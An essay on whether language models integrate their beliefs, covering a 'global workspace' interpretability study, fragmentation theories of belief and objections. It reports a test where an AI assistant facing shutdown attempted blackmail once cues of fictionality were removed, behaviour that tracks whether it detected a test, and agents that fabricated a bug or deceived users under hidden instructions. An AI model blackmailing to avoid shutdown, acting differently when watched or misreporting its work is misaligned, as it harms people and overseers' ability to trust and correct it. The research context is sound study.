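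Training on a single subject may exaggerate how far the effects spread. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such training biases a model's internal states strongly enough to reveal the training's subject. *Narrow finetuning is different*, a forum post, describes a model trained on false facts whose internal states showed signs of those facts even before a relevant question. Mixing ordinary text into the training data, as Slocum and colleagues did, made the facts less prominent, though models trained this way still believed them.

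## A shared workspace inside the model

Wang, Engels and colleagues changed many of a model's answers by adding a single vector to its internal state. This would be less surprising if many parts of the model used the same representations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such representations in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

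Gurnee and colleagues took the idea from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed for the human brain. According to the theory, the brain has many specialized processors for tasks such as vision and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the processors can use it. A person can then talk about that information, reason with it and apply it to an unfamiliar task. The theory equates being conscious of something with having it available in this way. Gurnee and colleagues test only for this availability in models and take no position on whether models have experiences.

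A workspace would give a model something close to general access, but only to the information that is in the workspace at the time.

### The Jacobian lens

People can usually describe what they are conscious of, so Gurnee and colleagues began by looking for states that a model could put into words. Suppose someone slightly changes a model's internal state at layer *l*. The change passes up through the remaining layers and alters the final state, both at the same token and at later ones. For small changes, a table of numbers called a Jacobian describes the effect. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per unit of change in one number of the earlier state. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 samples of text:

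*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)]

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the state after layer *l* at token *t*, *h*(final, *t*′) is the final state at the same token or a later one, and E is the average over all such pairs of tokens in all the samples. To read a state *h*, they multiply it by this average table and turn the result into probabilities as the model does with its final state:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

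The function norm rescales the numbers, and the matrix *U* gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The result is a ranked list of tokens that such a state tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many texts removes what is specific to how any one text uses a concept and leaves the general tendency to mention it.

In one test, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange", although the model wrote only the sentence. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, at higher layers, "seven".

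The lens also gives each word a direction in the model's internal state, which lets researchers replace one concept with another. Let the columns of *V* be the directions for "France" and "China", and let *c* be the amounts of the two in the state *h*. The swap is

*h* ← *h* + *V*(*c*′ − *c*)

where *c*′ is the same two amounts in reverse order. If the state contains 3 units of "France" and 0.5 of "China", it contains 0.5 and 3 afterward, and everything else in it stays the same.

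### One concept behind several answers

When Gurnee and colleagues swapped France for China in this way, Sonnet 4.5 gave Beijing as the capital of France, Chinese as its language and Asia as its continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that the model gave the yuan as the currency. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the same swap should not have changed all four answers.

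This worked much less reliably for other concepts. The researchers tried 192 swaps among countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. The answer that fitted the new concept ranked first in 76 cases, or 101 when they doubled the swap strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between number words did. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected before the swap. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or its representation of "three" may not match the direction the lens assigns to that word.

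The same directions carry intermediate steps in latent reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer to 6. On 50 two-hop questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new intermediate step 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

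Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number. This makes it less likely that the direction for "ant" already contains some of the answer "6".

Gurnee and colleagues also built a representation of each bridge entity without using the lens, and split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the researchers also held the lens directions for the bridge entity at their original values. Most of what the model represents about a bridge entity, such as a spider, therefore has little direct effect on this kind of reasoning.

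This seems to conflict with Shi's distinction between a word to say and an entity to read, because the model also reasons with the directions that prepare it to say "spider". Layer depth may explain the difference. Gurnee and colleagues find shared content from roughly 38 to 92 percent of the way up the model's layers, and above that mostly the next word of output. Fine-tuning may therefore put "Japan" only into those upper layers, too late for the second hop. Applying the lens to a model that has just learned Lena Hart's citizenship would test this.

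### What the model does without it

To find out what depends on these representations, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions from the state at every token, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for any words the model was about to produce, so that the removal would not prevent it from answering.

With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model could still judge whether a review was positive, answer multiple-choice questions and find an answer in a passage about as well as before. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on math problems fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning, probably because the intermediate results were then in the context.

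The boundary between the two groups of tasks is not entirely clear. Gurnee and colleagues classify recalling a single fact as automatic, but scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, also fell below Haiku's. They acknowledge they can't predict which tasks will need the shared representations.

A more precise experiment shows that one fact can affect the model's behavior by two routes. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal state. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected when a French sentence had been inserted into the Spanish text. Results were similar across eight passages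 in various languages.

The lens had shown "Spanish" in all of these tasks, even where the model did not depend on it. In another task, Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with line breaks at the right width, which requires tracking the number of characters per line. While it did this, the lens showed no numbers, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

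The route that produces Spanish text partly resembles a module, since its output did not follow the language encoded in the shared representations. But the rest of the model can still access the information this route uses. People in Julesz's experiment could not report the shift between the two dot patterns, whereas the model could report the line length when asked. After the swap, though, the model called a passage French while continuing it in Spanish. Experimenters caused that contradiction, but nothing in the model's processing corrected it.

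### Training what a model would say if asked

Shared representations can also affect behavior. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13. Recognizing the test seems to have contributed to its good behavior. The effect may partly come from its written reasoning, since removing these directions also reduced how often it wrote that the scenario was a test, from 71 to 3 percent.

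If a model reasons with the same representations it would use to speak, then changing what it would say in a situation should change what it does there, even if nobody asks it to speak. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. Take 10,000 tasks, have the model begin each one, and stop it at a random point.
2. Add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
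3. Have the model write a reflection on its situation, using principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. Remove the principles from the prompt and train the model to produce the reflection. Nothing else in the transcript counts toward the training loss.

Neither test included a request for a reflection. In the first, the model wrote progress summaries from transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself. Another model scored the summaries from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. Reflection training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. In the second test, the model played professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive users, for example by exaggerating a legal risk to earn higher fees. Training lowered the average deception score from 0.38 to 0.05.

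After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens while the model was still reading these prompts. Removing 176 directions for such words raised the trained model's score on the first test from 0.07 to 0.22 and left the untrained model's at 0.25, so almost all the improvement depended on them. On the second test, removing 63 directions raised the trained model's score to 0.23 and the untrained model's to 0.48. The difference between the models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of that improvement must have come from something else.

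This is direct evidence that training a model to state principles can change its conduct. The untrained model had written the reflections itself, with the principles in its prompt, so it could already state them, but it didn't tend to apply them when nobody mentioned them. However, training on 10,000 reflections on ethics could also have made the model's character more honest in general, much as training on insecure code can make it worse. The removal experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a more honest character might also depend on representations of honesty.

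### A readable set or a unified stream

The Jacobian lens covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses in a single token, so it picks up "blackmail" only as "black". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven", Sonnet 4.5 still said that the composer of *Swan Lake* was Russian. When they swapped directions constructed for the whole names, the answer changed to German. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the same limit. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the lens mathematically and proposes a change that helps it find intermediate concepts. Even a complete list of concepts would not show how the model relates them to one another.

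Other researchers have obtained similar results on open models. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but not of every detail about its structure. On some Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the bridge entity, which makes it less clear that the two are separate steps. *J-Space* (2026) applies the lens to the much smaller Gemma 3 4B and finds "spiders" in the middle layers for the question about webs, but does not test whether the model uses it.

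In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory, call the finding a landmark. They judge that Claude meets the theory's condition of global availability and shows preliminary signs of monitoring itself. Their first draft raised two doubts, which led Anthropic to run more tests. The first was whether information enters the workspace all at once, as it does in the brain. When the researchers fed Sonnet 4.5 a blend of two country names, its early layers represented the blend, but from about a third of the way up it had settled on one country. The second was about capacity, since about 25 lens directions are active at a time and people can hold only three or four items in working memory. But many of those directions belong to the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about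 six of them were present at once, and one or two in any single layer.

Dehaene and Naccache also point out that the brain's workspace sustains its own activity through loops, which are absent from a single pass through a standard transformer. They add that Claude has no lasting memory of particular events.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026) distinguish a set of widely usable representations from a unified stream, in which earlier contents influence what enters next. They find strong evidence for the set but want more evidence for the stream. The distinction matters for unity because two conflicting pieces of information could each be widely usable without the model ever comparing them.

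The shared workspace is also small, accounting for less than a tenth of the variance in the model's internal states. Automatic processing outside it can produce fluent text without it. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified what causes a representation to enter the workspace, so it is unclear when a fact stored in the weights will do so.

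## What the cases have in common and whether they show a divided mind

In most of the experiments, a model could state a fact but did not use it in another task. The table compares the main cases, and its last column gives the strength of unity that each failure counts against.

| Case | Source of the fact | Where it has no effect | Does the prompt or written reasoning help? | Newer models | Unity in question |
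|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed facts | Text that gives the fact in one order | Questions in the other order | Prompt: almost always. Writing: well for real facts, poorly for isolated invented ones | Still fail after fine-tuning; smaller gap for real facts | Full inference; general access when a list of options hides a known answer |
| Edited facts | A direct change to the weights, or brief fine-tuning | Consequences of the new fact | Prompt: mostly. Writing: partly | Still fail in 2026 tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights | Full inference; general access when the model reasons from the old fact |
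| Two facts to combine | Separate training documents | The second step | Prompt: yes, for short chains. Writing: usually | Much better with real facts | General access |
| Facts read in one language | Pretraining text, mostly in that language | Questions in other languages, especially in another script | Prompt: nearly always. Writing: partly | No clear improvement on isolated facts | General access |
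| A calculated best choice | The model's own written calculation | The choice that follows | No, since the calculation is already in the context | The best models' decisions fit their stated probabilities | Repair on reflection |
| The true law of gravity, after training on a false one | Pretraining | Physics problems | Criticizing the answer helps, but only in that conversation | Unclear | General access |

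These failures look similar in the models' behavior, but their causes range from a missing link between Daphne Barrington's film and her name to a preference for familiar buttons in the gambling game.

Still, in the first four rows, the model does well when a task resembles those that required the fact during training, and badly when it doesn't. Facts also spread further when they connect with something that many answers already share, as when GPT-3.5 linked a code number to Paris.

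### Similar failures in people

People also find some things harder to recall in reverse, though the effect is usually much weaker than in language models. Klahr, Chase and Lovelace found in experiments that people take longer to name the letter before a given letter of the alphabet than the letter after it. But the psychologist Michael Kahana has shown that when people study pairs of unrelated words, they can recall the first word from the second about as well as the second from the first. A language model that learns invented facts in one order usually scores near zero when tested in the other.

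People can also fail to check a question against what they know. In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that Noah took them. The mistake depends on the resemblance between Moses and Noah, and people would notice the error if the question used a name such as Nixon.

In a third experiment, Gick and Holyoak had people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. The readers then had to work out how to destroy a tumor with rays that would damage healthy tissue at full strength. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different sides. Only a minority thought of using the story unprompted, but most found the solution once the experimenters told them the story would help. Naming the original language of a fact had a similar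 but smaller effect on Gemini.

Lewandowsky and Kirsner asked experienced firefighters to predict how bush fires would spread. Even these experts made different predictions for physically identical fires, depending on whether the fire was one to bring under control or one that firefighters had lit deliberately to burn off fuel.

None of these failures requires a separate system for fear or anger. This weakens the integrated-agent argument, because if ordinary memory gives people only partial access to what they believe, a machine can have the same problem without copying anything from human emotion.

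One difference favors people, who can keep a correction after making it. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators*, reports that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. When he put these beliefs together, he concluded that both run northeast–southwest, and he went on believing it. A language model that corrects itself in writing starts its next conversation with the same weights as before.

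### An atlas instead of a map

Lewis explains his mistake by saying his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, and different situations brought different fragments into use. Both fragments included the belief that the street and the railroad were parallel, but one held his belief about the street's direction and the other his belief about the railroad's. He never reasoned from both fragments at once, so he never reached the contradiction. A mind like this can also miss true conclusions when the premises are in different fragments, much as a model can know whom Russ married and where Hay was born but be unable to say where Russ's spouse was born.

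Philosophers often represent a person's beliefs by a single set of possible worlds, containing every way things might be as far as she is concerned. She believes *P* if *P* is true in all of these worlds. If she believes both *P* and "if *P* then *Q*", she must also believe *Q*, because *Q* is true in every world where both are true. Lewis and Robert Stalnaker turned to fragments partly to avoid this result. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, thinks the more basic problem is that the standard picture uses the same beliefs to explain everything a person does.

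His example is a friend whose television went dark when a thunderstorm cut the power to the house. The friend then went upstairs to check email on a computer that needed the same power. The friend clearly knew that computers run on electricity, but that knowledge played no part in the decision. Allowing the single set of beliefs to contain contradictions would not help either, because Lewis never acted on an impossible picture of Princeton. He acted on one consistent picture when he was on Nassau Street and on another when he was by the railroad. Egan therefore replaces the single map by which a person steers with an atlas (an image he takes from Seth Yalcin) and a record of which map guides which behavior.

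In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) call such a record an access table. Each row pairs a situation with the information a person can use in it. They compare memory to a phone book sorted by name. It contains the same listings as one sorted by number, but finding who has the number 545-3899 would mean reading hundreds of pages. Gemini had to search in much the same way for the free-diver who swam with the Kraken.

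An access table for a model that has just learned about Lena Hart might look like this:

| Task | What the model uses |
|---|---|
| Name her country | She is a citizen of Japan |
| Name her country's head of state | She is a citizen of her old country |
| Name the head of state after writing "Japan" | She is a citizen of Japan |

The access table gives more information than saying that the model has contradictory beliefs. Elga and Rayo make this point with a witness who picks thin, bearded men out of police lineups but helps an artist draw a fat man without a beard. A second witness might do the reverse. Both have contradictory beliefs about the beard, and only their access tables distinguish them.

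Egan adds that new evidence may update some fragments and miss others. If every update reached every fragment, the fragments would grow more alike, and it would be hard to see how anyone became fragmented. He also notes that people who give up a belief may keep conclusions they drew from it. Both points apply to models. An edit can change a model's answer about which club a footballer plays for without changing its answer about his league, and a model trained on the written-out consequences of a fact can retain them after the fact itself has been changed.

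Some fragmentation may be unavoidable. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the structure of human memory*, argues that philosophers have assumed an idealized memory, and that properly judging whether a person's actions are rational requires a theory of how memory works and why it divides beliefs into compartments. Perfect consistency may also require too much computation. A hundred simple statements can be true or false in 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to go through them all. Faster methods exist for many sets of statements, but no known method is fast for every set. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some philosophers conclude that complete consistency is the wrong standard for people.

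This rules out full inference for any real reasoner, but not general access. A mind can use the fact that a dog is harmless without comparing it with everything else it believes, though it has to find the fact at the right moment, and searching everything takes time. Egan points out that someone driving around Baltimore is better off not using their knowledge of New Brunswick's streets. General access requires only that the driver could use that knowledge if it mattered.

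### Are the fragments modules?

The philosophers who explain fear by modules mean a system that certain information cannot enter, whatever the cue. Elga and Rayo describe a neurological patient, D.F., who comes close to this. She couldn't report which way a slot was tilted, either in words or by turning a card to match it. But information about the tilt still guided her hand when she posted the card through the slot, which she did without error.

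Most of the failures in language models differ from those a module would cause, because a suitable cue removes them. A model given a list of names can use a fact about a celebrity that it could not otherwise recall from a description. A model asked to find the error in a text returns to the true law of gravity. The failures also vary from one fact to the next, depending on the wording and order of the training text, whereas a module would exclude a whole kind of information. The closest thing to a module was the route that kept Claude writing in Spanish after researchers changed the language in its shared representations to French.

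Fragmentation therefore describes these failures better than modules do, but it may not explain them. Elga and Rayo also use an access table for D.F., and they say that its rows need not correspond to parts of the mind. Such a table could equally well describe a mind with modules, a badly organized memory or a strange set of habits.

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that the theory is trivial. According to the theory, people act on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But the only sign that a fragment is active is that people act on the beliefs in it, so the theory amounts to the claim that people act on a belief when they act on it. Norby thinks research on memory already explains the examples. How easily people recall something depends on how recently and how often they have recalled it, and on cues. Someone who can't name Oregon's capital may recall it when given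 the letters "Sal". These influences apply within a single memory system as well as between systems, so he doubts that fragments correspond to anything psychologically real.

With language models, researchers can do better than a trivial theory, because they can predict many failures from the training text alone, for example by checking whether a description came before a name or whether the second fact in a chain ever appeared in a practice question. For false claims taught through documents, how plausible a claim is to the original model predicts fairly well whether the training will succeed. But these predictions come from facts about training and layers and would work equally well without the idea of fragments, so Norby's objection is largely right. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, try to avoid the problem by tying fragments to the way a mind stores beliefs.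 This is easier to test in a model than in a brain, and the evidence that fine-tuned models store a fact and its reverse as separate entries gives the approach weak initial support.

Some failures occur even when the thinker has accessed all the relevant information. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a bad chess player who considers both the rules and the position of the pieces and still chooses the worse move. A theory of fragments implies that some of this information was missing when the player decided, which seems false. Similarly, DeepSeek V3 sometimes had two atomic numbers in its internal states and failed to add them. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* considers both fragmentation and limits on how thinkers process the representations they have as approaches to such cases. Schwarz has also suggested that a mind may fail to use information because converting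 it from one format to another is too hard, or because the relevant part of its "database" is poorly indexed. This general suggestion closely matches Shi's finding, where a new country was present as a word to say but not as something to reason about.

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo represent a mind by many sets of degrees of belief, one for each kind of choice. One result can be explained without this fragmentation. Smolin and Wilder needed only one degree of belief to predict the most capable models' answers about a patient whose whole profile was in the prompt. So when all the facts are in the prompt, these models behave much like a reasoner with a single set of beliefs.

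### The case against premise 2

Premise 2 of the integrated-agent argument is that everything an artificial reasoner knows is available to everything it does. This is false of today's language models. Qwen2.5-7B still answered "Rome" in the gelato case, and other models failed to pick out a composer they could name. In both cases, the models failed to use a fact they had, rather than failing to draw a further conclusion. There are still at least three ways to defend the premise.

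A defender can partly blame the failures on fine-tuning and editing, which put facts into a model in an unnatural way and may integrate them less well than pretraining does. But facts learned in pretraining also fail to propagate. In Shi's comparison, most of the shortfall on two-hop questions remained when both facts came from pretraining. Nobody had edited GPT-4 when it failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, and the gap between languages also concerns facts from ordinary pretraining text.

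The defense has another weakness that seems to me more serious for the argument's purpose. The argument is a prediction about what happens when a reasoner learns that one of its motivations rests on a mistake. If the correction comes after pretraining and has to last, it will usually arrive through further training. The better integration of older facts doesn't help much if the correction is new.

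**The failures shrink as models improve.** Some rows of the table provide good evidence for this. Newer models are much better than GPT-4 at combining real facts without writing out their reasoning, and the best models' decisions closely match the probabilities they state.

Progress has been less even for isolated facts, which newer models carry from one language to another much less well than mathematical skills. Even the strongest models often fail to recall stored facts unless they reason in writing. So capability seems to help most with facts and skills that a model has used in many ways, and less with facts it has seen in only a few documents. Premise 2 may become nearly true for the capital of France long before it does for an obscure correction.

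**The reasoner is the whole system.** A model can use much more of what it knows when it writes out its reasoning and searches for documents than it can in a single pass through its weights. Most people would say someone knows a phone number even if they need a moment to recall it. This is the best of the three defenses, and it makes some of the results on latent reasoning look less important.

But such a system still has to look for the right fact. Egan's friend had plenty of time on the stairs to think about the computer, but nothing prompted the thought. The same can happen to a system with a search tool if nothing in the task suggests a search. Elga and Rayo call information accessible only if it is immediately available, since anyone with enough patience can find the name that goes with a number in an ordinary phone book. If a system finds the relevant correction in 95 percent of the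 decisions it bears on, a motivation that the correction undermines could still affect the other 5 percent without anything in the system detecting a conflict.

Even a model that finds the relevant fact may not act on it. A reasoning model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F recalled the usual advice, considered it and still chose 450°F. In the gambling game, the model had just calculated which button to press. Written reasoning therefore makes repair on reflection more common but doesn't guarantee it, and premise 2 requires general access.

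A more unified system may also not always be better. Egan argues that fragmentation can limit the damage when a mind forms beliefs unreliably, because a false belief then misdirects less of the mind's behavior. For example, the model that learned the false law of gravity could still recognize it as false when asked. In a perfectly unified model, the false law might have replaced the true one everywhere, leaving nothing to correct it with. A designer worried about false training data might therefore want some fragmentation.

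### From facts to motives

Even if a future system has general access, the integrated-agent argument still requires the system's motivations to depend on its beliefs each time those motivations arise. An access table doesn't establish that they do. Elga and Rayo say that the table predicts what someone will do only when combined with information about what they want, and it doesn't show where those wants come from.

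Elga and Rayo mention an example from the philosopher Tamar Gendler that shows the difference. A traveler realizes she has left her wallet at home and borrows money from a friend. When the friend hands it over, she reaches for her wallet to put the money in. She has access to the fact that her wallet is at home, because she has just acted on it by asking for the loan. She reaches for the wallet out of a habit that once suited the facts and persists even though they have changed.

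Training can produce habits like this in language models. After LLaMA-7B was rewarded for answering in German as the chatbot Pangolin, it tended to answer in German under other chatbots' names too. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a model to keep using the belief that first led to the rewarded behavior.

As evidence on the other side, Llama 3.3 70B acted on some preferences it had only read about, and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved more honestly after training to reflect on honesty. But neither experiment started with a motivation that rested on a mistake and then corrected the mistake, as the argument requires. The proposed ladder test would do this. Until someone runs that test or a similar one, the step from integrated beliefs to responsive motives is an assumption.

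### Does an incoherent model have beliefs?

A defender of premise 2 might reply that a model which contradicts itself so easily doesn't believe or know anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating something inside a model as a belief. It should be accurate on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. It should be coherent, which includes staying the same when someone paraphrases a sentence. It should have a uniform format across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on numbers. And the model should use it to produce its output.

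The evidence on these conditions is mixed. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had identified true statements with more than 80 percent accuracy. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when they added sentences containing "not". The probes had apparently found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences rather than truth itself. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite a study that found different directions for truth in positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

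However, they treat all four conditions as matters of degree. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that isolated states that don't cohere with one another would not be beliefs, but he required only a largely coherent system. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but are disposed to act as if they weren't. He thinks it isn't quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it. That seems a fair description of a model that has just learned Lena Hart's citizenship, but not of the same model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France.

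Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask instead whether a model ought to be coherent. They argue that no standard of rationality applies to a model with only pretraining, just as none applies to a toaster. Such a model is trained to predict text, and the text contradicts itself, so a model that reproduced the contradictions would be doing what it was trained to do. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions. Standards of coherence start to apply to a model when its training also aims at truth, for instance when human raters reward truthful answers.

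They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. Ask it whether *p* is the case, and let *a* be the total probability of all the ways of saying yes and *d* that of all the ways of saying no. The degree of belief is

cr(*p*) = *a* / (*a* + *d*)

Suppose a model is asked whether Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, and it says yes with probability 0.6, says no with probability 0.2, and otherwise avoids the question. Its degree of belief that he is a citizen is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If it gives the same answers when asked whether he is *not* a citizen of Syria, its degree of belief that he is not is also 0.75. The two degrees of belief then add up to 1.5 instead of the required 1.

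The philosopher James Joyce's argument shows what is wrong with this if the aim is truth. Each degree of belief gets a score equal to the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Whether or not DiCaprio is Syrian, the model's total is 0.25² + 0.75², or 0.625. Degrees of 0.5 and 0.5 would total 0.5 either way, so the incoherent model could get closer to the truth without learning anything about DiCaprio. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of degrees has a coherent alternative that scores better whichever statements are true.

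Hofweber and colleagues think it makes no difference whether an editing tool caused an incoherence. Changing a belief from outside isn't a rational process, but a model that aims at truth ought to be coherent again afterward. It may still be hard to tell whether a contradiction comes from poor reasoning, because the model also learned from contradictory text. To separate the two causes, they suggest training models on text with a known amount of contradiction. In their early results, a model's probabilities followed the amount of contradiction in its training text.

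So poor coherence makes it less clear what a model believes about particular subjects, but it doesn't show that the model believes nothing. A stricter standard for knowledge wouldn't help the integrated-agent argument either. If a reasoner fully knew a fact only when it used the fact wherever it was relevant, Premise 2 would be true by definition, and a model that recited Lena Hart's citizenship without using it would not know it yet. But the argument's conclusion would then be only that a mistaken motivation disappears once the correction reaches everything the reasoner does, including whatever produces the motivation. That is close to a tautology, and it gives no reason to expect that teaching a model the correction will get it that far.
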